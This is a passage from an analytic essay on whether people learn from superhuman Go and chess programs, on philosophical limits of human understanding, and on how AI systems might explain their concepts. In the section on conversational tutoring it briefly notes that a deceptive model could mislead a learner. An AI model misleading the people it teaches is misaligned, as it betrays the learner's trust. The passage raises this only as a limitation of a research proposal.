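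Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had also improved, so copying KataGo's choices cannot explain all of the improvement. But a player could have memorised a program's second choice, or the first choice of a different program.

Moves 21 to 50 also improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so players could hardly have memorised the right move for the whole board. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because someone who knows an eight-move corner pattern can use it at move 25 of an otherwise new game. The corner study shows that professionals were learning such patterns in large numbers.

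A third test used positions in which the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Players who had memorised only that line would not know how to reply, but replies in these positions had improved too. However, programs can provide a reply to any departure, so professionals may have memorised replies to the likely ones when preparing for a game.

To test the novelty result, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the archive. They dated these moves just before superhuman programs arrived, so human games that copied them would no longer count as novel. The trend hardly changed. But at 60 moves each, this is only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own screens. Novel moves also came earlier when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers measured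 the quality of all moves that differed from KataGo's, but not of the novel ones separately, so it remains unclear whether the new moves that players found for themselves were good.

An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), studied 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. It divided the period at AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. Between those dates, players could study AlphaGo's published games, but the average gap between their moves and Leela Zero's barely shrank. The gap shrank markedly once they had Leela Zero itself.

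South Korea's military service provided a natural experiment. Men must serve 18 to 24 months, usually without a powerful computer and with little time to study. The gap narrowed for players outside the army and stayed roughly flat for those inside. Soldiers also played at most one tournament a month and had less contact with other professionals, so the lack of a program was not their only disadvantage. With so few games, the researchers could also have missed a modest improvement.

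Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players needed to see the program's reasoning as well as its moves. This was reasoning only in a loose sense, since players saw a list of candidate moves with probabilities and continuations. Starting in 2017, however, they could analyse any position, try an alternative move and see at once how much worse it was. A published AlphaGo game shows a move in only one position, but with Leela Zero a player could find out where the same move stops working, which they need to know to use the idea elsewhere. The timing of the improvement also fits memorisation, since an engine on a player's own computer supplies far more lines to memorise than a few dozen published games.

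In the Korean games, the gap narrowed over each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game. Corner patterns end long before that, so players had probably learned some judgement that they could apply in new positions. It is uncertain how far this extends, because in their larger study Shin and colleagues report the improvement for moves 21 to 50 of the game but not for moves 51 to 60.

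The Korean professionals showed no improvement in their moves after each player's 50th. If they had learned general concepts from the programs, one would expect some improvement in the middle of the game, where the positions are new every time. They may have concentrated on openings because preparation is useful there. *The dual edges of AI* reports that professionals now spend less of their thinking time on the standard patterns and more on later moves, as one would expect if they knew the opening in advance.

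The scoring method could also hide progress later in the game. A mistake lowers a player's chance of winning more in a close game than in one that is nearly decided. If better openings keep games close for longer, the same mistake on move 120 now lowers that chance more than before, and players would have to improve just to keep the average drop constant. Measuring mistakes in points of territory would largely avoid this problem.

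### Practice and a changing group of players

A player can also improve by practising against a program without learning any new idea from it. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied practice against chess computers, which went on sale in the late 1970s and were much weaker than the best players. Western players could buy them, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of Piezunka's business school, a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union. According to Choi and colleagues, the study covered 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000, and Soviet players had access to the computers from 1989.

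Access to a chess computer improved players' results, apparently because it replaced human training partners, who were scarce. Only players weaker than the machine benefited. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes. That skill belongs to H−M, what only people know.

Go professionals might have improved for the same reason. Choi and colleagues tested this with Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015 with an Elo rating just below 2,000, when the best people were rated around 3,800. They found no improvement after its release. Practicing against a weak program evidently did little for professionals, but a very strong one might help more. Since 2017, players have used the same programs as opponents, for analysis and to study openings, and we can't separate the effects of these uses from game records.

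Other changes in training are a less likely cause. Quality of play was almost flat for 66 years, even though professionals changed how they studied many times. It then rose within a few years of the programs' arrival. A general improvement in coaching also would not easily explain why the rise was smaller in Japan and absent among soldiers.

Average quality could also have risen because stronger young players replaced weaker old ones. Both large studies of move quality account for this by comparing each player's games with that player's own earlier games. Choi and colleagues also adjust for the opponent. These comparisons still leave out players who stopped playing, perhaps because they could not adapt to the new style, so the results apply only to professionals who stayed. The corner-pattern figures cover whoever was playing each year, so turnover could affect them more, but the pattern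 went from almost no games to nearly a fifth of them too quickly for retirements alone to explain the change.

### Fights that depend on each other

Move quality is a poor indicator of style. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures tension, meaning how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another. When tension is low, a player can settle one corner without thinking about the rest of the board, but when it is high, a move that saves one group of stones may endanger another.

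They used KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point on the board, from −1 for certain White ownership to +1 for certain Black ownership. From this they built a network of connected groups of stones and contested empty areas. They then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the estimated ownership of each group or area changed, written Δ. After several such trials, they gave each link between two groups, or between a group and an area, a weight:

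weight = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19

The first factor shrinks as the distance *d* between the two grows, on a scale *L* that gets shorter as the board fills up. The second is large when the same stones repeatedly change the prospects of both. The third adjusts for how close a group is to capture or, when the link is with a contested area, for the open space at stake. The number 19 is the width of the board.

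Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table *W* that holds all these weights, meaning the largest number λ for which some list of values *v*, one for each group or area and not all zero, satisfies *Wv* = λ*v*. It measures how strongly a disturbance can spread from link to link. With four groups and links of equal weight *w*, the tension is *w* if the groups are fighting in two separate pairs and 3*w* if each group is linked to all the others. A single pair joined by a link of weight 3*w* also has a tension of 3*w*, so one intense local fight can have the same tension as many connected fights.

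Cerioli and colleagues applied the measure to about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. The average tension, summed over the first 200 moves, was stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals since 2016 have played with more tension than those of 2000–2015, but slightly less than Leela Zero. An earlier study that Cerioli and colleagues cite found that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised, which is similar to the timing of the later part of the change in tension.

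Greater skill alone probably doesn't explain the increase in tension. Among amateurs, tension falls as rank rises, because beginners get into crowded local fights that stronger players avoid. If the same held among professionals, better play alone would have lowered tension.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from programs, but it began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. They note that early programs using tree search, such as the first versions of Crazy Stone, appeared around when the rise began. Professionals probably learned little from these programs, which played at amateur level, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit even from the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. The rise may instead reflect a change in fashion, or in which tournaments and countries supplied the games. Whatever started it may have continued after 2016, so we can't attribute the whole increase to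 AlphaGo and its successors.

It is also unclear how much the new tension resembles a program's whole-board coordination. To distinguish such coordination from local fighting, Cerioli and colleagues plotted games by the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. Recent professionals' games were close to those of engines playing at equal strength, mainly because professionals now capture more stones than their predecessors did. They also play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones. Among beginners, captures and close contact go with high local tension, so some of the increase in professionals' tension may come from local fighting.

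Tension was already rising between 2008 and 2016, while the quality of professionals' first 60 moves stayed nearly flat, so a more complicated style did not by itself bring better openings. People also still play complicated positions less well than programs do. In games that are still balanced, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game as the fights accumulate, while the error rates of the engines that Cerioli and colleagues studied stay low.

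## Are there ideas that people cannot conceive or cannot learn?

Go professionals took up the engines' corner patterns within a few years, but the South Korean players' moves after their 50th did not improve. They may have had less reason to prepare for that part of the game, or the ideas behind the programs' middle-game play may be out of people's reach. "Out of reach" can mean at least four things, and people often take evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

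### Four claims

The weakest claim is that nobody has thought of a particular idea yet. This was once true of every discovery, so it does not imply a limit on human minds.

A stronger claim is that people are very unlikely to find the idea by themselves. The engines' corner patterns are an example. Professionals adopted them quickly, which suggests that an idea can be easy to learn even when it is hard to find.

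People may also understand an idea well enough to explain it after a game but be unable to use it during it. A chess player with two hours for 40 moves has an average of three minutes per move and may not consult notes. If an idea takes 20 minutes of calculation to apply, using it six times would leave no time for the other 34 moves.

The strongest claim is that no human could ever grasp the idea, whatever the teacher, the method or the time allowed. It is therefore not proved when people fail to find the idea or to learn it from one set of lessons.

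### Hamming, Fodor and McGinn on the bounds of the mind

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) suggests that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds and smells that dogs can detect and people cannot. He was trying to explain why mathematics works so well in science, and one of his partial answers was that evolution favoured brains with useful models of the world. Those brains think well about things of roughly our own size but have great trouble with the very small and the very large, and evolution may have blocked other directions of thought completely.

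Hamming's comparison with sounds and smells makes unthinkable thoughts seem possible, but it also suggests how people might get around such a limit. People cannot hear most bat calls, but biologists have recorded them, measured their pitch and worked out how bats use the echoes. To show that some ideas are beyond people, Hamming would need an example of a limit that no instrument or notation could overcome, and sounds and smells don't provide one.

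The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) used the term epistemic boundedness for the idea that the make-up of the human mind limits the kinds of problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. A mind that can form only certain concepts may be unable to state some hypotheses. One reply is that people can acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. For example, a patient can think and ask sensible questions about a disease while relying on doctors to say exactly what it is. But this helps less in chess, because being able to refer to "the concept in these puzzles" doesn't enable a player to find the next move.

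A mind could have limits other than a shortage of concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds syntactic, abductive and implementational limits, and distinguishes the limits of individuals from those of societies. In chess, a syntactic limit might prevent a player from combining familiar concepts in the required way. An abductive limit would keep the right hypothesis from occurring to the player. An implementational limit might be too little memory to hold all the necessary lines at once. The last two limits do not make an idea impossible to grasp, since the player could understand the hypothesis if someone else suggested it and could record the lines in a notebook.

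In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn gave a precise form to the strongest claim, that there are ideas people cannot conceive. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A dog's mind, for example, is presumably closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that consciousness seems so hard to explain because human minds are closed to that property.

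The definition is useful because it makes closure relative to a type of mind. People can grasp ideas that are closed to dogs, and other minds may be able to grasp ideas that are closed to people. But the difficulty of a problem is weak evidence of closure, because people have solved problems that once seemed hopeless.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, 2017) raises another objection. McGinn wants to show that people can't reach a true theory, but the paper argues that he shows at most that they couldn't grasp it intuitively. Physicists, for example, can state quantum mechanics and use it to predict experiments very accurately, although many find it impossible to picture. Similarly, the grandmaster who called one of AlphaZero's pawn sacrifices "not natural" had followed the program's line and could repeat it. A feeling that a move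 is alien is therefore poor evidence that nobody can understand it.

### Wolpert on language and mathematics

David Wolpert's *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) makes the most detailed case that some ideas are inconceivable to people. One of his arguments is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favor only mental abilities useful enough to justify the energy they require. An ability needed for a complete science but useless to our ancestors on the African savanna would therefore probably never have evolved.

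This is a good reason not to assume that people can conceive every idea, but it doesn't show that any idea is beyond them. Abilities that evolved for one purpose often serve others, as when people play chess. Wolpert recognises that books, computers and accumulated culture have greatly extended human abilities, but he doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species we can assess lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, so humans probably lack them too. Laplace's rule of succession puts a number on this. If all *n* cases so far have had some property, the probability that the next one has it is

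(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Treating humans as a random draw from a billion species gives them about a one-in-a-billion chance of being the exception. But humans already differ from other species in exactly the abilities under discussion. The same calculation would make it almost certain that people can't write, since no other species can.

Wolpert bases one argument on the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, such as "1 + 1 = 2", and a proof is a finite sequence of such strings. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a tool that evolved for conversation could express all of reality. People might believe it can only because they have no other way to describe reality.

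Finite strings cannot express everything. They can all be listed in order, starting with the shortest, but no list can contain every real number, so most real numbers have no finite description. Whether this matters to physics is an open question, but it doesn't matter to chess or Go, which have a finite number of positions. Even a complete table of the best move in every position would be a finite string, though far too long to write out. AlphaZero's network is also a finite list of numbers that its developers can store in a file, so whatever the program has learned is already in the kind of notation that Wolpert considers too limited for the universe.

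A person could not read and understand the file, and another of Wolpert's arguments might explain why. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question. Human brains might likewise be unable to conceive of some equally basic mental tools, and a mind that had them might find a simple pattern where we see only millions of numbers. Wolpert excludes ordinary ignorance. We will never know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but we understand what we don't know. He also excludes the proofs by mathematicians such as Gödel that some truths are unprovable, since people can describe those limits.

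Wolpert's essay is itself made of finite strings. If such strings leave out part of reality, the missing part might contain a refutation of his argument. He replies that mathematicians are in a similar position, because no sufficiently powerful system of axioms can prove its own consistency, yet they trust their theorems anyway. He is right that the mere possibility of a refutation is no reason to reject an argument, but by the same reasoning, we shouldn't believe in inconceivable ideas just because they are possible. Wolpert concedes that we can't settle the matter with our present abilities, and hopes that more capable successors, biological or artificial, will be able to.

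### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable idea?

Suppose such a successor did report an idea that no human could grasp. Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) considers a similar case. We can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonians seem to have concepts we lack. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating anything. We have only their word for it, and we may have mistranslated what they said.

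Davidson rejects the view that different people, cultures or periods may organise experience through conceptual schemes so different that no translation between them is possible. He identifies a scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another, so a scheme completely different from ours would belong to a language that was largely true but untranslatable. He argues that we can't make sense of this idea, because we have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. For example, to say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we have to translate it and say that it is true if and only if snow is white.

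He then turns to languages that we can translate only in part. When a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", we could conclude either that the friend can't tell the two kinds of boat apart or that the friend uses the word differently. We can choose between these explanations only by assuming that most of the friend's other beliefs are true. The same applies to a completely foreign speaker. Disagreements and gaps make sense only against a large background of agreement, so we could never have grounds to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from our own.

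Davidson's argument is a good one against the idea that a chess program's knowledge is entirely alien. People and engines play on the same board, by the same rules, and to win, and researchers rely on this shared background whenever they interpret a move. They could explain the bishop's detour because they already knew what a weakened king is. Davidson accepts that a shared background also lets us make sense of local gaps in understanding, and the knowledge that only machines have is a gap of this kind.

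But games also provide evidence of a kind that Davidson's Saturnians could not provide. A program that keeps winning has got something right, whether or not anyone can translate it. When one version of AlphaZero teaches another, researchers can check whether the student has learned anything by testing it on new positions. Neither winning nor teaching another program depends on human language, so a researcher could find good evidence that a program has a useful idea before any person understands it.

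Davidson's step from translation to thought is also open to question. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that alternative conceptual schemes could exist even if every language were translatable, and that Davidson reached the opposite conclusion through an equivocation. A simpler problem with applying his view to learning is that an idea with no translation into present-day English may still be learnable, because learners can add new words to their language. At most, Davidson shows that we could not identify a completely foreign set of concepts, which doesn't rule out thoughts that no human could have.

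### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, and a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, then other minds could be faster and have more memory than ours, but they could not have thoughts that we are in principle unable to have. Deutsch adds that claiming people can never explain something amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

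This is a strong reply to the comparison with dogs, because people can extend their memory without any obvious limit by writing things down, and dogs can't. The argument applies to any mind that can't do more than an ordinary computer. Wolpert also considers minds that can do more, but AlphaZero runs on ordinary computers, so the argument applies to it.

But carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. A patient person could work out AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by hand. Each of a layer's 16,384 activations combines 256 numbers from each of nine squares, which takes 2,304 multiplications. The 19 main layers do this twice each, so the total is

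16,384 × 2,304 × 38 ≈ 1.4 billion

At one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, this would take about 450 years. The person would then know that White is slightly better, but not why. Deutsch's conclusion also requires that a person who can follow any procedure can understand any explanation, which computer science doesn't establish.

His claim is also limited to things that have an explanation. If an evaluation has no summary shorter than the calculation itself, there is nothing for a person to understand, and the program doesn't understand it in Deutsch's sense either. No such example can refute his view, so it is of little help to a player. A person could in principle master an idea that takes 450 years to learn, but no chess player lives long enough to do so.

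### A machine's discovery in five generations

Experiments can test whether people are unlikely to find an idea, and whether they can learn it once a machine has found it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, by Levin Brinkmann, Thomas Eisenmann and colleagues, is the most direct test so far. The researchers paid 1,155 people to play a simple game and divided them into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations consisted only of people, 600 in all. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all the players in later generations were people.

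Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. A link gave 0, 100, 200 or 400 points or cost 50. Players saw only the links from points they had visited. They could earn 200 points per move almost from the start, but to reach the links worth 400 they had to take at least three losses. A player who avoided every loss could score at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. The best strategy could score

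3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

After three moves, a player using the best strategy is 750 points behind one who collects 200 on every move. The best strategy takes the lead only on the seventh move. Someone who tries one or two losses therefore sees no benefit and has good reason to stop.

The machines learned by a method that estimates the total future reward of each move. After a move, training pulls the estimate towards

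reward + 0.99 × (the highest estimate for any move available next)

Suppose a machine has learned that a position offers seven moves worth 400 each, or about 2,717 in total after a discount of 1% per move. A loss of 50 that leads there is worth −50 + 0.99 × 2,717, or about 2,640. Eight moves worth 200 each total only about 1,545 after the discount, so the machine learns to take the loss. By the same calculation, it then learns to take the loss before that one, and so on back to the start. Training began with random moves, including losses that a person would avoid. The 20,000 rounds of training took about five minutes. People in the first generation also had five minutes to practise, and completed six networks in that time.

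Later players practised on two networks, then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation. They chose one to learn from, without knowing which players were machines. On each of four networks, they watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated them, and tried the network themselves. Finally, they played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those moves. The networks kept changing, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

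### What the players learned

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first generation of learners chose a machine as their teacher. People in all 15 of these populations learned the strategy, and nine populations kept it to the end.

The averages below come from the researchers' statistical models:

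| Learners | Mixed populations | Human-only populations | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation of learners | 1,887 | 1,482 | 405 | 59 |
| Last generation | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 | 82 |
| All four generations of learners | 1,844 | 1,534 | 309 | 57 |

The difference between the mixed and human-only populations shrank by 176 points. The mixed populations lost 72 points, probably because some learners failed to pass the strategy on. The human-only populations gained 104 points, mostly without the best strategy, so they must have become better at the short-sighted one.

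After learning from another player, 39.8% of people in the mixed populations wrote a description of the strategy of accepting losses, compared with 1.9% in the human-only populations. Beforehand, the figures were 2.7% and 1.7%. The three people who classified the descriptions did not know which population each came from. Players never saw one another's descriptions, so those who could describe the strategy had worked it out from the moves alone. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles also had to work ideas out from moves, but this experiment had a comparison group.

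The researchers counted a population as keeping the strategy if at least one player in every generation averaged more than 2,000 points. This is a low bar, and the average score in the mixed populations stayed below 2,000. They also report that every player in the last generation of the mixed populations could trace a chain of teachers back to a machine. But this was true even in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so these chains show only whom people chose to copy, not what they learned.

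The strategy's survival in nine populations doesn't establish that it would last. All 15 populations had it in the first generation of learners and nine still had it three generations later, so about 16% of those that still had it lost it each generation. At that rate, fewer than two of the 15 would have it after ten more generations. A real community is much larger than eight people, can write its ideas down and can go back to the machine, which should all help it keep the strategy.

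The general idea behind the strategy was also familiar. Anyone who has paid for training to get a better job has accepted an early loss for a later gain, and chess players do the same when they sacrifice a piece. The participants had the concept but didn't realise that it applied to this game. Brinkmann and colleagues say that people could discover the strategy, but that this was extremely rare given their limited time and attention. One success in 600 is evidence that people were unlikely to find it in a few minutes, but not that they would fail if they had a month.

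### Three conditions, and how narrow they are

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to have a lasting effect on how people solve a problem. People must be unlikely to make the discovery themselves. They must be able to learn it and pass it on. Its advantage must also be easy to recognise, so that people choose to copy it.

The researchers explored these conditions in a simulation with three strategies, which earned 600, 1,400 and 2,200 points on average. They varied how often a simulated person discovered the best strategy and how reliably a learner copied it from a teacher. Machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to discover it on each attempt. Suppose a person finds it once in 10,000 attempts. A human-only population makes about 56 attempts over five generations, so it has about a 0.6% chance of finding the strategy. Three machines make about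 nine attempts in total, but each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, so their chance of finding it is 60%.

The machines' discovery survived to the last generation when learners copied the most successful of five possible teachers and copying was fairly reliable, but it almost always disappeared when they chose a teacher at random. The machines made a lasting difference only to strategies that were hard for people to find and moderately hard to copy. These results follow from assumptions the researchers built into the simulation, so they are a check on the researchers' reasoning and not separate evidence about people.

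The researchers adjusted the task over several pilot studies before all three conditions held. In the first, people could see the whole network but could not find the best strategy, or repeat it after someone had shown it to them. In the next, only four of ten could reproduce or describe it, even with written instructions. When the researchers simplified the game, most people could learn the strategy, but some also discovered it without help. The researchers then hid the unexplored parts of the network, which stopped people from working backwards from the large rewards, and removed networks in which taking losses brought no benefit. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people imitated the strategy without a mistake.

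The final experiment therefore shows that such discoveries can exist, but the pilots suggest that they may not be common. In the pilots, strategies that required an exact number of losses were too hard for people to learn in the time available, although a person can state such a rule in one sentence. In the final version, it was right to take a loss whenever one was on offer. Few ideas in chess are that simple, because a player has to know when a sacrifice works, so the pilots are more relevant to chess and Go.

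The engines' corner patterns in Go were hard to find but easy to learn, and they meet the third condition because a program displays the advantage as a winning probability next to the move. The bishop's detour in chess meets that condition less well. Its benefit appears only in certain lines several moves later, and a player could learn almost nothing from one game about whether the idea was good, so a player who doesn't trust the engine has little reason to adopt the idea. However, the conditions don't predict which ideas people can learn, because the only way to find out how hard an idea is to teach is to try teaching it.

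### What can a game test?

Games are well suited to measuring how hard an idea is to learn and how much effort it takes to use. They can hardly reveal an idea that people cannot conceive, because a person can check any single line of play. A grandmaster who finds one of AlphaZero's moves strange can still play through the program's continuation, confirm that every move is legal, and see the checkmate or the extra piece at the end.

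A whole plan can have too many lines for a person to check, even when each line is easy to understand. Suppose a plan takes ten moves, five by each side, and Black has 30 possible replies at each turn. White needs only one good answer to each reply, but that still leaves 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines to check. At one minute per line, this would take 46 years. A concept is valuable because a player can use it to choose which few lines to look at.

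Someone who defends the strongest claim could answer that a person might follow every line in a set of prototypes and still be unable to conceive of the concept the prototypes share. This is possible, but a failure to learn a concept, such as that of one of the four grandmasters, could have many other explanations.

Researchers could at least distinguish ideas that are hard to understand from ideas that take too much time or effort to use. They could teach players a concept, then test some of them with three minutes per puzzle and others with an hour, a notebook and a board to move pieces on. Players who succeed only with the extra time and aids understand the idea but can't use it in a game. If players still fail, the researchers could try more examples, a different teacher or a simpler version of the concept. An idea that a weaker program learns easily, but that strong players can't learn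 by any of these methods, would be the best candidate for one that people cannot grasp, though another teaching method might still succeed.

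## How could a program explain what it knows?

Players who can't learn a concept from worked examples might still learn it from an explanation. In the bishop's detour, AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 to provoke Black into moving a pawn to h6, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who chose 9.Be3 could replay that line, but it didn't come with a name for the idea, a statement of when it applies, or an explanation of why 9.Bg5 was better than 9.Be3.

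A human coach would supply all three. Researchers have proposed several ways for a program to do the same, and have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

### New words

Been Kim, a DeepMind researcher who worked on the AlphaZero study, argued in a 2022 essay that people need to develop a language for dealing with machines. Kim's premise is that people and machines form different concepts, and that even a concept they seem to share may differ in detail. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

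Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin". A useful word has the right level of detail. "AlphaZero readily gives up material" is too vague to help anyone choose a move, while a list of activations is too specific because it describes only one position. A new word may also reduce confirmation bias. A player who classifies 9.Bg5 as "provoking a weakness" may think there is nothing to learn, and miss that AlphaZero provokes the weakness well before it is needed.

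Whoever names a concept must also decide what its examples have in common. "Bishop's detour" fits 9.Bg5 but not 21.Qd2, the quiet queen move that illustrates the same concept. A name for both would have to mean something like "a quiet move that prepares a later sacrifice".

One objection to new words is that people can describe any new idea by combining existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist, but say it could be too long to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words make an idea easier to discuss, but it doesn't show that they make it easier to grasp. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

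Even the names of familiar chess themes may be of limited use. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave language models chess puzzles along with the names of the relevant themes. They scored each attempt by the estimated chance of winning from the final position. OpenAI's o3 scored about the same with the names (0.61) as without them (0.62), while a weaker model improved from 0.20 to 0.32. When given the engine's best moves against several replies, o3 scored 0.85 and the weaker model scored 0.60.

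### Teaching a language model a new word

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new word to a model and trains only that word's embedding. The training requests use the word, as in "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new word. Each request comes with a chosen response that shows the concept the word should stand for and a rejected response that doesn't.

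For each response, let *g* be the logarithm of its probability under the current embedding divided by its probability before training. Writing g⁺ for the chosen response and g⁻ for the rejected one, the training loss in its standard form is

loss = −log σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻)) − log σ(βg⁺)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and *β* sets how sharply the loss reacts. Both values of *g* start at 0, so the loss starts at about 1.39. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

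The researchers tried this on Gemma, a small Google model, with seven simple concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They trained each word on 700 questions, with three sampled responses to each, and tested it on 100 others. On average, each new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples.

They then asked the model what each word meant. To check the answers, they replaced the word in the request with the model's description of it and tested whether the behaviour stayed the same. Long descriptions, which a stronger model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

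A synonym can work on machines but make no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from Gemini, another Google model.

AlphaZero has no vocabulary, so a chess version would need a language model that can also play well. Researchers could train a new word on requests for a move, with AlphaZero's lines as the chosen responses and natural moves like 9.Be3 as the rejected ones. They could then ask the model what the word means and check whether that description alone leads it to AlphaZero's moves in new positions. Neither paper tries this. People would have to take the same test, because the description may rely on machine-only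 synonyms, which work for the model but not for people. The word would also inherit any fault in the examples, so it would mix several ideas if the concept vector behind them did.

### Teaching through conversation

A player who can talk to the program can ask about 9.Be3 directly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Kim, Hewitt and others, proposes that a language model should teach people about itself over several turns. The model should offer help without waiting for the right question, and keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands. The learner should in turn come to understand the model better. The paper calls this agentic interpretability, in contrast to methods that inspect a network's internal workings.

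The teaching method draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. In the proposal's hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles suited to the player and answers questions.

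For the bishop's detour, such a tutor might ask the player for a move and get 9.Be3. It could then show the same position with Black's pawn on h6 and ask what White can now do. A player who finds the queen sacrifice only needs to learn how to provoke the pawn move, while one who misses it would have to study the sacrifice first. To teach when the idea applies, the tutor could finish with positions in which provoking the pawn move gains nothing.

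The proposal lists several weaknesses. The method depends on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one could mislead the learner. A conversation may also leave out important parts of what the model knows, so the proposal favors direct inspection for safety-critical uses. Because the learner's answers shape the lesson, two players may have very different conversations, and small changes in wording may change the model's responses. This makes it hard to repeat an experiment or tell which part of a lesson helped. Conversations also leave no fixed explanation for other people to examine, although the model could write a summary at the end.

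A controlled study comparing the tutor with worked examples could still show whether the tutoring works as a whole. A more basic problem is that a tutor can't explain 9.Bg5 if its account of the position is wrong.

### Commentary from a model that can play

General language models write fluently but play chess much worse than engines, which output only moves and numbers. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) combined the two in a system called QUEEN, described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a Leela chess network to a small language model so the language model can use the network's activations as it writes. They first trained the connection on questions with verifiable answers, such as which pieces can give check.

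The next stage resembles AlphaZero's training loop, with explanations in place of probabilities. QUEEN suggests three moves in a position and explains the positions they lead to. Another language model merges these into one explanation of why the best move is better than the others. The researchers filter out results with worse lines, then train QUEEN to write the merged explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its estimated rating from 1,782 to 2,697 on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,071. Each estimate is based on only 32 games.

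QUEEN explains ideas less well than it plays. GPT-5.6 Sol rated QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, and its own 3.61. Sol may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues also regard this as a weakness, because the training can pass on mistaken descriptions from one round to the next. QUEEN might therefore find 9.Bg5 and still describe its purpose wrongly.

### Are the explanations true?

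*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) checks chess commentary by splitting it into small claims. A language model then tests each claim with tools that can list the squares a piece attacks or get an evaluation from Stockfish. GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable claims wrong when it wrote without such tools and 9.2% wrong when it had them.

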